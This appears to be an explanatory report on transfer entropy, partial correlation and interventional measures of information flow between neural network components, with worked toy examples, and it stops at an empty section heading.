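# Transfer entropy and partial correlation as measures of directed information flow in neural networks

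## What do "information flow" and "controlling for a layer" mean in a neural network?

Transfer entropy and partial correlation are two statistics for estimating how much information one part of a system passes to another. Transfer entropy measures how much one variable's past helps predict a second variable, beyond what the second variable's own past predicts. Partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after subtracting what other variables predict about each. It takes less computation than transfer entropy and assumes linear relations. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, use both statistics to trace which parts of a network influence which others. Both require only recordings of the network's activity.

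### The network as a fixed computation

A neural network is a formula whose constants, called weights, come from training. In the simplest design, the feedforward network, the formula consists of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. A component is any part whose output a researcher can record, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, and its activation is the number or vector it outputs on a given input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons and heads as parts of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables that the model uses.

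In a feedforward network without shortcuts, the first layer can affect the third only through the second. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, doesn't have this restriction. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, the embedding. This starts the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention heads, transform the vector at each position separately.

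Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced this description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the residual stream equals the embedding plus the sum of all earlier outputs. Layer 20 can therefore still use what a head in layer 2 added, unless a layer in between cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do cancel earlier contributions. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a much later one gives what they call virtual weights, which connect the two layers directly, skipping everything in between. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, accordingly treat a transformer as a graph in which any component's output can reach any downstream component, adjacent or not.

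How much content bypasses the intervening layers has to be measured. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted linear maps that predict the residual stream at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, from the stream at an earlier layer for the same token. For many features at layer 10, the maps from one or four layers back predicted almost perfectly, explaining more than 95 per cent of the variance. The number of such features fell as the gap widened, and it was lower at layer 20. They take a good fit as a sign that the stream carried the feature forward, and a poor fit as a sign that later layers computed it anew. The study covers one model and leaves out movement between tokens, but it gives reason to expect that a network carries some features forward and computes others anew in later layers.

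### Inputs as the only source of randomness

Entropy and correlation describe things that vary, but a trained network run without sampling has no randomness. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, locate the randomness of language models in the step where a program draws the next token from the model's probabilities. Even that step is deterministic once the weights, context, random seed and numerical environment are fixed. The activations for a given text are computed before the draw, so the same text gives the same activations.

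Rounding can cause small differences between runs of the same computation. Computers add long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on which other requests they are processing at the same time, and a different order can change the last digits of the result, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The underlying routines are still deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows a large matrix multiplication giving the identical result a thousand times. Researchers can remove most of this variation by keeping the batch of texts fixed.

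Every probability in what follows is therefore a probability over a set of inputs. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), an early attempt to measure information in networks, uses a set of 4,096 equally likely input patterns, so the probability that a layer is in a given state is the share of those patterns that put it there. A different set of inputs would give different probabilities for the same network. For example, a neuron that responds to French text is constant over a set of purely French prompts, so no statistic computed on that set can link it to anything.

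### Entropy, mutual information and control

As a toy example for the definitions, suppose a network runs on four equally likely prompts. Component A outputs 1 on French prompts. Component B, some layers later, outputs 1 only on French questions.

| Prompt | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| English statement | 0 | 0 |
| English question | 0 | 0 |
| French statement | 1 | 0 |
| French question | 1 | 1 |

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A is 1 on half the prompts, so its entropy is 1 bit. B is 1 on a quarter of them, which makes it easier to guess, so its entropy is lower, at 0.81 bits.

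Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy of Y left once X is known. For example, suppose B is always 0 when A is 0, and is a coin toss, which has 1 bit of entropy, when A is 1. The average, H(B|A), is 0.5 bits. Since H(B) is 0.81 bits, I(A;B) = 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, because learning B reduces uncertainty about A by the same amount, so it has no direction.

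Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), is the information that X and Y share once Z is known. It is computed by grouping inputs with the same value of Z, calculating the mutual information within each group, and averaging the results weighted by each group's probability. Controlling for Z therefore means comparing only inputs on which Z is the same. Suppose Z is whether the prompt is a question. Among statements, B is always 0, so A provides no information about it. Among questions, B equals A, so they share 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, up from 0.31 without the control. If Z is instead the language of the prompt, A is constant within each group and the conditional mutual information is zero.

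Controlling for a layer means doing the same operation with the layer's whole activation vector as Z. The vector is long and its entries are continuous, so two different inputs almost never produce the same vector, and each group would contain only one input. Researchers have to approximate by dividing activation values into intervals or by assuming a simple form for the relation between the variables.

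Estimates of mutual information can depend more on the approximation than on the network. *Opening the Black Box* sorted activations into 30 intervals, computed each layer's mutual information with the input, and followed it through training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the true value cannot change during training in a deterministic network of this type. It is infinite for continuous inputs, and for a finite list of inputs it equals the entropy of the input (12 bits for 4,096 equally likely patterns) at practically any setting of the weights, because the layer encodes every input in fine differences between activations. The reported changes came from the intervals, and according to Goldfeld and colleagues they tracked how tightly the activations clustered. Defining "information flow" as how much information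 about the input reaches a given layer is therefore almost meaningless for such networks. This report uses the term more narrowly, for what one component contributes to another.

Correlation, the simpler tool, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It can be zero even when A predicts B well. For example, if B is high whenever A is either very high or very low, no sloping line fits. To control for a third variable Z linearly, the analyst uses regression to find the best straight-line prediction of A from Z, subtracts it from A to get the residual, does the same for B, and correlates the two residuals. In the toy case, A and B have a correlation of 0.58, and regressing the question property out of both raises it to 0.71. As with the rise in bits, this happens because the control removes variation in B that A did not contribute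 to.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Whether controlling for a variable helps depends on where that variable sits among causes and effects, which the statistic does not show. *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation* (Reid, Headley and colleagues, 2019) describes the three patterns that cover the basic cases in neuroscience, where researchers have long inferred links between brain regions from recordings.

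In a chain, the source influences a mediator, which influences the target. The source and target are dependent, and controlling for the mediator removes that dependence if no other path connects them. A residual stream provides many other paths. In a chain, controlling for the mediator removes real influence that the source has on the target through the mediator.

In a fork, one cause has two effects that do not influence each other. The activations of two heads that both respond to French text will rise and fall together even if neither head uses the other's output. Controlling for the common cause removes this dependence too, as it should, because neither head influenced the other. Recordings of the three variables alone may not distinguish a chain from a fork, because both can show the same dependence before the control and none after it. Reid and colleagues regard an unmeasured common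 cause as the worst case, because the analyst cannot control for it.

Controlling for a collider, a variable that two others both influence, has the opposite effect: it creates a dependence between those two that was not there before. Suppose component D outputs 1 on questions, and component C outputs 1 if A or D does. Over the four prompts, A and D are independent, with a mutual information of zero. But among the prompts where C is 1, any that is not French must be a question, so A now carries information about D. The conditional mutual information I(A;D|C) is 0.19 bits, all of it created by controlling for C. Reid and colleagues describe the linear version, in which regressing out a collider that two independent signals both increase leaves a negative correlation between them. Colliders are hard to avoid in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum of many components' outputs.

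### Recording and intervening

The methods so far are observational, meaning that the researcher records the network's activity and computes measures from it. In an intervention, the researcher instead sets an activation by hand and observes what changes downstream. Reid and colleagues use this contrast to define a cause as an event without which the effect would not have occurred. Intervening takes a few lines of code for a neural network on a researcher's own computer, but is often impractical in brains.

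The least selective intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Activation patching is more selective and replaces the activation with the one the same component had on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a standard example. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The patch doesn't change what the two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the sentence is about a place. In ordinary patching the change can spread to every later component, but path patching confines it to a single target and can therefore show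 whether one component affects another directly or through others.

Interventions can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda point to backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables a head that matters for a task. In one measurement, backup heads compensated for about 70 per cent of what was lost, so the disabled head looked less important than it was.

The main obstacle is the number of runs required. Exact patching takes a separate run for each component on each prompt (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). Patching A once and recording everything after it shows A's overall effect on all later components, but isolating the direct link between two components takes a run for each pair. The models that Li and Subramani examined have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and up to 350,208 MLP neurons. That makes about 700,000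 pairs of heads and blocks in the largest model, and about 61 billion pairs of neurons. Recording activations without patching takes one run per prompt, and the same recordings can be used for every pair.

Attribution patching, like observational statistics, takes little compute. It uses gradients, the slopes of the model's output with respect to each activation, to estimate the effects of all components in a single backward pass. The estimates can be far off, though in an example that Zhang and colleagues give for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error. Li and Subramani compared two such shortcuts on the same tasks, one based on gradients and one that replaces the gradient with a relevance score passed back from layer to layer. Of all the heads and MLP blocks that either method picked out, only 23 per cent were picked out by both. A researcher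 who wants a map of the whole network thus has reason to try statistics computed from recorded activations, as long as it is clear what those statistics can establish.

Two different wirings could produce the four-prompt table. B could combine A's output with a signal that the prompt is a question, or it could detect French on its own from the embeddings, without using A. The entropies, mutual information and correlation would be the same in both cases. Ablating A would distinguish them, because B would stop responding to French questions under the first wiring but continue under the second. Without that experiment, how well can we tell from recordings and a well-chosen control whether A passes something to B or both respond to the same thing?

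## What is transfer entropy, and why is it only an observational measure?

Transfer entropy attempts to measure directed information flow while controlling for the target's own past. *Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) proposed it for pairs of time series, such as the heart rate and breathing rate of a sleeping patient.

### The definition

Take a source X and a target Y, both recorded at regular time steps. An analyst forecasts the next value of Y twice, first from the last k values of Y alone and then from those values together with the last l values of X. Transfer entropy measures how much the second forecast improves on the first:

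T(X→Y) = Σ p(yₜ, y past, x past) · log₂ [ p(yₜ | y past, x past) / p(yₜ | y past) ]

The fraction is the probability of Y's actual value given both pasts, divided by its probability given Y's past alone. For example, suppose 0 and 1 are equally likely given Y's past, and adding X's past raises the probability of a 1 to 90 per cent. If a 1 follows, the logarithm is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. If a 0 follows, X's past was misleading and the logarithm is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. The sum weights each case by how often it occurs, which here gives 0.53 bits. The sum can't be negative, even when some of its terms are.

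This total is a conditional mutual information with Y's past as the control:

T(X→Y) = I(Yₜ ; X past | Y past) = H(Yₜ | Y past) − H(Yₜ | Y past, X past)

Transfer entropy has a direction, unlike mutual information, because exchanging X and Y gives a different quantity. Schreiber derived it from coding. Transfer entropy from X to Y is the number of extra bits per time step needed to compress the record of Y if one assumes that X's past is irrelevant.

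The analyst has to choose k and l. Schreiber considered l = k and l = 1 the natural choices for the source, and usually preferred l = 1 because it takes less computation. If k is too small, the measured transfer entropy can be positive when there is no transfer. Suppose two coin tosses set Y's first two values in each run, and Y repeats that pair for the rest of the run. X copies Y one step late and has no effect on it. With k = 1, Y's last value doesn't help predict its next one, but X's last value predicts it perfectly because it equals Y's second-to-last value, which Y is about to repeat. Over many runs, the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. With k = 2, it is zero. Lizier and Prokopenko (2010), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, therefore define the ideal measure with an unlimited target history, which in practice means as long a history as the data can support.

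Schreiber noted that transfer entropy computed by sorting continuous values into intervals settles at a finite value as the intervals shrink, unless the coupling is deterministic. In that case, it grows without limit.

The idea of judging influence by prediction is older than transfer entropy. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, built on a suggestion by Norbert Wiener and counted one series as a cause of another if leaving it out of all the available information makes forecasts of the other worse. Granger's practical version uses linear forecasts, and *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) notes that it is equivalent to transfer entropy for jointly Gaussian variables.

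A related measure, directed information, comes from communication engineering. James Massey defined it in 1990 by taking the information that the source's past and present values give about the target's present value, given the target's past, and summing it over every step of a sequence. According to *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012), Massey needed it because the usual definition of a communication channel ruled out feedback from receiver to sender. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko, who had already defined a quantity of the same form as transfer entropy and applied it to the behaviour of two monkeys.

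### Shared history and shared inputs

Before 2000, researchers often gave mutual information a direction by adding a delay, computing I(Yₜ ; Xₜ₋τ) for a lag τ. Schreiber objected that this does not distinguish information passed from one system to another from information they share because of a common history or input.

He tested transfer entropy and delayed mutual information on a row of 100 sites. Each site's next value depends on its own current value and that of its left-hand neighbour, so influence can travel only to the right. At one coupling strength, the whole row settled into a pattern that alternated in space and time. Delayed mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, even though the row was only repeating itself, and transfer entropy was zero. Over the full range of coupling strengths, transfer entropy from right to left stayed consistent with zero, while delayed mutual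 information was often positive in both directions.

Delayed mutual information can also miss a real influence. In a second version of the row, Schreiber recorded only whether each value was above or below one half. Delayed mutual information was consistent with zero in both directions, but transfer entropy correctly showed a weak influence to the right.

Schreiber described the improvement broadly, writing in the abstract that the influences of common history and common inputs "are excluded by appropriate conditioning of transition probabilities". *Unravelling the Flow of Information in a Nonequilibrium Process* (2025) uses similar language when it reports the argument that transfer entropy "captures purely exchanged information between the subsystems".

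Conditioning on Y's past removes a shared influence only to the extent that Y's past already contains information about it. Suppose a hidden signal S reaches X after one step and Y after two, and X and Y are not connected. S is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the delayed mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit in each of the following cases.

If S keeps the same value throughout a run, Y's past determines Y's next value and the transfer entropy is zero, as Schreiber intended. If S repeats its previous value nine times out of ten, Y's past leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next value. X received that value one step earlier, so X's past removes that uncertainty, and the transfer entropy is 0.47 bits. Conditioning on Y's past has removed only about half of the shared influence. If S is a new coin toss at every step, Y's past doesn't help predict its next value, and the transfer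 entropy is the full 1 bit.

Schreiber wrote that to exclude a known common driver, the analyst has to control for it explicitly, if the computation is feasible. In the data from the sleeping patient, who had sleep apnea, delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of resolutions. Schreiber cautioned that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger.

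### Two systems with the same recordings

The coin-toss case shows why no amount of data on X and Y can establish whether X influences Y. In system 1, X is a fair coin tossed at every step, and Y copies X one step later. In system 2, X and Y both copy a hidden fair coin S, X after one step and Y after two.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for X | Xₜ is a fair coin | Xₜ = Sₜ₋₁ |
| Rule for Y | Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ | Yₜ = Sₜ₋₂ |
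| Transfer entropy, X to Y | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Transfer entropy, Y to X | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Yₜ after setting Xₜ₋₁ to 1 by hand | always 1 | still a fair coin |

In both systems, the record of X is a sequence of fair coin tosses and the record of Y is the same sequence one step later, so the two joint distributions are identical. Transfer entropy depends only on that distribution, so it is the same for both systems, and a longer history or a larger sample would not distinguish them. Only the intervention in the last row distinguishes them, as ablation would distinguish the two wirings behind the four-prompt table.

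Granger warned in 1969 that the test can show "spurious causality" between two series if a third series drives both and the analyst leaves it out.

Even when S is recorded, transfer entropy can fail to distinguish a fork from a chain. With S in the control set, the transfer entropy from X to Y in system 2 correctly falls to zero. But it also falls to zero if S drives X and X drives Y, even though X then determines Y.

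### Influence without transfer

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, described the existing measures of information flow as correlational and built an interventional one. They compare the task to tracing water in a river by adding a dye that does not occur there naturally. Their measure, for a source X, a target Y and a set of other variables Z that the researcher also holds fixed by hand, is

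I(X→Y | Ẑ) = Σ p(z) p(x | ẑ) p(y | x̂, ẑ) · log₂ [ p(y | x̂, ẑ) / Σₓ′ p(x′ | ẑ) p(y | x̂′, ẑ) ]

A hat marks a value that the researcher has set. The numerator is the probability of y after setting X to x. The denominator is the average of that probability over all settings of X. If setting X makes no difference to Y, the two are equal and the flow is zero. With no Z, the flow from Xₜ₋₁ to Yₜ is 1 bit in system 1 and zero in system 2.

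Tian, Hou and colleagues (2022) show in *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* that transfer entropy and interventional flow are both conditional mutual informations. Transfer entropy is calculated from the probabilities in the recordings, while interventional flow is calculated from the probabilities that would hold if someone set the source and the controls directly.

Ay and Polani also give a case in which transfer entropy misses an influence. Two units each hold a 0 or a 1, and at every step each copies the other's value. They start in opposite states, (0,1) or (1,0) with equal probability, so both keep alternating. Each unit's next value depends entirely on the other unit, but its own past already predicts that value perfectly, so knowing the other unit's past can't improve the prediction. The transfer entropy is therefore zero in both directions, while the interventional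 flow is 1 bit. If the units instead ignored each other and inverted their own values at each step, the recordings and the transfer entropy would be the same, but the interventional flow would be zero.

Schreiber's alternating row of sites is another such case. He counted the zero transfer entropy there as a success because no new information was moving. But the sites were still coupled, so changing one by hand would have changed what its neighbour did next. Granger had accepted this limit from the start. Under his definition, a series that its own past predicts exactly can have no cause other than its own past. He conceded that this may seem contrary to common sense in special cases, but found it hard to write a testable definition that would cover them.

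### Predictive transfer and causal effect

Lizier and Prokopenko respond to these cases by separating two concepts that earlier work had often treated as one. They define information transfer as how much knowing the source's state helps predict the target's next state, and causal effect as what happens to the target if someone changes the source. They use transfer entropy to measure information transfer and Ay and Polani's measure for causal effect.

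To compare the two, they simulated a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and update together by a fixed rule. A cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they chose, rule 54, most of the row settles into a repeating background, and small disturbances called gliders travel across it and collide. They ran 10,000 cells for 600 steps.

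With a target history of 16 steps, transfer entropy was close to zero in the background and high at the gliders. Interventional flow was about equally strong in both places, because changing a neighbour changes a cell's next state in the background as well. Lizier and Prokopenko consider both results correct. In the background, each cell's past is enough to predict it, which they describe as information storage. A glider breaks the pattern, and its arrival can be predicted only from the neighbour it comes from.

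They also measured transfer entropy from cells two places away, which can't affect a cell within one step. It was positive, with a profile much like the immediate neighbour's, because the distant cell was correlated with the neighbour that did have an effect. When they controlled for all the cells that feed into the target, the spurious transfer disappeared. They call the measure complete transfer entropy when it controls for every causal contributor other than the source.

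Complete transfer entropy can come very close to causal effect. For influence from the left-hand neighbour, it averaged 0.193 bits with a history of 16 steps but 0.521 bits with a history of one step, against an interventional flow of 0.523 bits. According to Lizier and Prokopenko, the two can agree only if the control set contains the target's other causal contributors and the target's history covers exactly those past values that affect its next state. The two copying units don't meet the second condition when their own past is included, because it has no effect on what they do next. Without that past in the control, the measure gives the correct 1 bit. For the self-inverting units, however, the past belongs in the control, and the analyst can't tell from the recordings which pair they have.

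For the averages to agree, every combination of source and control values must also occur in the data. In an example from Ay and Polani, this condition fails. Units A and B both copy the same coin toss, and a third unit C copies A. In a variant, C copies A only when A and B agree, and a separate coin toss sets its value when they differ. A and B never differ in the recordings, so both versions produce the same data, and the conditional mutual information between A and C given B is zero in both. But when B is held fixed, the interventional flow from A to C is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second.

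The remaining condition is that the source must have the same distribution whether the analyst observes the control values or sets them. This holds, for instance, when the source is independent of the target's other contributors. The automaton met the condition only approximately, which explains the small gap between 0.521 and 0.523. Even when data nearly meet all the conditions, Lizier and Prokopenko, in the 2008 preprint of their paper, call complete transfer entropy "neither a direct nor exact measure of causal effect".

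They defend transfer entropy as a description of how a system computes. The information needed to predict a cell's next state splits into a part from the cell's own past, a part that one neighbour adds, and a part that the other neighbour adds once the first is known. The last two parts are transfer entropies. In this breakdown, the copying units store one bit and transfer none, while Y in system 1 stores nothing and receives one bit. Interventional flow doesn't provide such a breakdown, and it didn't pick out the gliders. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) reject even this reading in *Information Flows?*, arguing that some influences belong to several variables jointly and can't be assigned to a single source.

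The accounting describes transfer only if the sources are causal. The sum works equally well in system 2, but it attributes to X a bit that came from S. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore recommend establishing the causal sources first, by intervention where possible, before measuring transfer entropy from them. Causal sources are easier to establish in a neural network than in most systems, because the network's code shows which components can feed into which. The requirement that all combinations of values occur is harder to meet, since every activation is computed from the same input and some combinations may never appear.

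## How can transfer entropy be defined between layers, where there is no time series?

Schreiber's definition needs a sequence of time steps and a past for both the source and the target, as in a recording of someone's heart rate and breathing. A forward pass, the single run through the layers that turns an input into an output, has none of these until the analyst decides what to treat as time. On a given input, each neuron or head computes one activation per token position. That activation has no earlier value, and the computation starts over with the next input.

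Researchers have replaced time with layer depth, input order, training progress or token position. This choice determines what counts as one observation and what the analyst controls for, so two studies that report "transfer entropy" may have measured different things.

### Layer depth as time

The most intuitive choice treats each layer as a time step. Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy*, part of an online catalogue of methods for finding and testing circuits in transformers, defines the transfer from a component X at layer ℓ to a component Y that lies k layers later as

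T(X→Y) = H(Y at ℓ+k | Y at ℓ+k−1) − H(Y at ℓ+k | Y at ℓ+k−1, X at ℓ)

This is Schreiber's formula with layer numbers in place of times and a target history of one step. Schreiber can draw thousands of observations from one long recording because the same rule operates at every time step. But each layer of a network has its own weights, so the step from layer 3 to layer 4 follows a different rule from the step from layer 4 to layer 5. The analyst therefore has to fix the two layers and collect observations across prompts.

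The target's past is harder to define. Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* gives a linear version of the formula for attention heads. Head i counts as a cause of head j if head i's activation explains variance in head j's activation that the activation of the head numbered j one layer earlier does not. But head 5 in layer 8 is not an earlier state of head 5 in layer 9. The two heads have separate weights, and their shared number is arbitrary, because swapping the numbers of two heads in a layer, along with their weights, would not change the model's outputs.

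The residual stream has a past because it exists at every layer. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) treats it as a system that evolves from layer to layer, and finds that its individual entries show strong continuity across layers. An entry's own past should therefore predict much of its present value, leaving less for any source to add. The formula can also miss a source's most direct contribution when source and target are several layers apart. If X writes to the stream at layer 5 and the target is the stream at layer 9, the control is the stream at layer 8, which already contains what X wrote unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

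Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* gives a second formula under the same name:

T(X→Y) = I(Y ; X | Pa(Y) \ X)

Pa(Y), the parents of Y, is the set of all components up to Y's layer that could influence Y, and "\ X" removes X from that set. The formula doesn't include Y's own past, and only the order of the layers stands in for time. It resembles Lizier and Prokopenko's complete transfer entropy, which controls for every other causal contributor, but theirs also includes the target's history.

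The second formula, taken literally, gives zero for every component of a transformer. The embeddings can influence Y through the residual stream, so they are among Y's parents. They determine X completely, because the network is deterministic. Given the embeddings, X therefore adds no information about Y, even if Y depends heavily on X. A useful version has to leave out or approximate some of Y's parents.

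Mechanistic Validity assigns both formulas to the same script, called OCSE, and describes it inconsistently. The abbreviation usually stands for optimal causation entropy, an established procedure for choosing control sets. According to the page with the second formula, the script estimates conditional mutual information between all pairs of components, repeats this on random subsamples of the data and keeps the links that appear often enough. The page with the first formula describes it as measuring how perturbations of one component spread to later ones, which would make it an interventional measure rather than an observational one. The Granger page describes it as measuring natural variation. Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* predicts that the scores will correlate with transfer entropy and take less computation, which suggests that they are a different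 quantity. The code would show what the script computes, but it does not appear to be public, and the pages that give the formulas report no results from running it.

### Successive inputs as time

Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter (2017), in *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks*, treated the sequence of inputs as a time series. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, and ran it on 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. They recorded each node as 1 if its activation exceeded 0.001 and as 0 otherwise. Within each class, they treated each image as one time step. Their formula compares two predictions of a node's state on the current image, one from its own state on the previous image and one that also uses the source node's state on the previous image. If the source and target are not in adjacent layers, the formula also conditions on nodes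 in the layers between. They averaged the results over the ten classes.

A trained feedforward network retains nothing from one image to the next, so a node's state on the second image depends only on that image. If the images in a class come in random order, the source node's state on the first image can't help predict the target node's state on the second, and the transfer entropy is zero however strong the connection. Herzog and colleagues nevertheless report a mean transfer entropy of 0.8 across the network, when the maximum for a node with two states is 1 bit. It is hard to see how their formula could produce that value unless the images were in a very regular order or the actual calculation compared activations on the same image.

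They added weak feedback connections between pairs of nodes whose transfer entropy was below a threshold, and accuracy rose from 85.5 to 94.6 per cent. When they shuffled the feedback weights, accuracy fell to 18.3 per cent, so the placement of the connections mattered. But the strength of each connection also depended on the number of layers it spanned, and a rule can be useful for placing connections without measuring how much information one node passes to another.

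Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021), in *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, build a series during training by logging each neuron's output on every training sample. They convert each output to 0 or 1 with a threshold, then compute transfer entropy between neurons in adjacent layers, controlling for the target neuron's state on the previous sample. They multiply each weight update by one minus the transfer entropy, which makes updates smaller where the measured transfer is large. In *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (2024), they apply a similar method to larger image classifiers, using only the last two layers to limit the computation.

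During training, one sample can affect the next, because the error on the first changes the weights that process the second. Transfer entropy between successive samples can pick up this effect, as well as any gradual drift in how often the two neurons are active. But one layer passes an activation to the next within a single sample, so a formula that relates successive samples does not measure that step.

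*Transfer Entropy in Deep Neural Networks* (Andonie, Caţaron and Moldovan, 2025), a later overview by the same group, reports that long series from large datasets give values of only 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, too small to help training. Unrelated series would give values of about this size, because an estimate from a finite sample is rarely exactly zero. For two independent series of 0s and 1s, the estimate averages roughly 1.4/N bits, where N is the length of the series, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ bits for 10,000 samples and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for a million. Andonie and colleagues got their best results by computing transfer entropy over a single batch of inputs, which gives larger values, but shortening the series raises the estimate even when there is no transfer.

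The same effect may partly explain another finding by Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024). In *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy*, transfer entropy between adjacent layers falls during each epoch (one pass through the training data), which they interpret as the network discarding irrelevant information. For their small networks, they recompute the value after each sample until the end of the epoch. If the series grows as they do so, the estimate would tend to fall even between unrelated neurons.

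Training can also supply the time axis. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) records one value per unit for each training sweep and computes transfer entropy between layers from those series. It studies grokking, in which a model starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Transfer entropy here measures whether changes in one layer during training help predict later changes in another. This is a reasonable way to study learning, but it doesn't describe what the finished network does with an input.

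### Token position as time

A language model generates text one token at a time, so each attention head's activations form a time series. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that transformers "permit multiple temporal interpretations" and choose to count each generated token as one time step. For every prompt, they generate 100 tokens and record the magnitude of each head's output vector at each token. They then measure the information that two heads' current values together provide about both heads' next values and split it into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, but they don't compute transfer entropy.

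Schreiber's formula could also be applied to the same recordings, and here the past does affect the present. Attention reads from earlier token positions, and the model takes each token it has generated as input for the next. But if a head in layer 3 changes a head in layer 9 at the same token, the effect occurs within one time step, and the formula would miss it because it uses only the source's values at earlier tokens. Massey's directed information also includes the source's present value, so it would count this effect. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) uses directed information to describe how language models generate text, not to trace links between their components.

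Barham (2025), in the University of Central Florida doctoral dissertation *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy*, uses transfer entropy to map information flows between transformer components and responds to criticisms of the method. The abstract does not state what serves as the time axis or what the maps showed.

In a recurrent network, each unit updates repeatedly, using its own previous value and those of other units, and the update rule stays the same at every step. The units' values therefore form time series, and Schreiber's definition of transfer entropy applies unchanged. Ay and Polani's two units that copy each other are a very small recurrent network. *Using Transfer Entropy to Understand Information Flow and Connectivity in Neural Networks* (2022), a University of Chicago thesis, applies transfer entropy to larger simulated networks whose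 units have firing rates, as biological neurons do.

### One network, several answers

The toy network from the first section, with its four equally common prompts, shows how much the choice matters. A outputs 1 on French prompts, D outputs 1 on questions, and B outputs 1 on French questions. Suppose A and D are in layer 1, and B is in layer 2 and reads both. Each component writes to its own entry in the residual stream, and B's entry is 0 until layer 2.

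Under Mechanistic Validity's first formula, the control is B's entry after layer 1. It is always 0, so controlling for it changes nothing, and the transfer from A to B is their plain mutual information of 0.31 bits. Under the second formula, the control is B's other parent, D, which gives the same 0.5 bits as controlling for whether the prompt is a question. (This assumes that B reads only A and D, and not the embeddings.)

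If the analyst treats successive prompts as time steps, the transfer entropy from A to B depends on the order of the prompts. In random order, A's value on one prompt can't help predict B's value on the next, so the transfer entropy is zero. It is positive if the prompts repeat in a fixed cycle of English statement, English question, French statement and French question. B is 1 only on the French question. Among the other three prompts, A is 1 only on the French statement, which comes just before the French question. On those three prompts, B's current value leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about its next value, and A removes all of it. Averaged over the whole cycle, the transfer entropy is 0.69 bits.

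| What counts as time | Control | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth | B's own entry one layer earlier | 0.31 bits | 0 bits |
| Layer order | D, the other parent | 0.5 bits | no counterpart |
| Successive prompts, random order | target's value on the previous prompt | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Successive prompts, fixed cycle | target's value on the previous prompt | 0.69 bits | 0.5 bits |

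The weights and B's dependence on A are the same in every row. In the last row, the transfer entropy from B to A is 0.5 bits, although B has no effect on A. After a French prompt, B's value shows whether the cycle is about to return to English, which is enough to predict A.

If the analyst applies the first formula to heads by number, it gives still other answers, which depend on how the heads are numbered even though the numbering doesn't affect the computation. Suppose B is head 2 of layer 2. If D is head 2 of layer 1, the formula controls for D and gives 0.5 bits. If the source, A, is head 2 of layer 1 instead, the formula controls for A and gives zero.

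In a deeper network, one must also choose whether to control for the layers between source and target. Herzog and colleagues control specifically for nodes in those layers. The second formula in Mechanistic Validity controls for all the other parents, including these nodes. Moldovan and colleagues avoid the choice by measuring only adjacent layers. None of them computes the linear equivalent, a partial correlation that controls for the intervening layers.

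### Where the direction comes from

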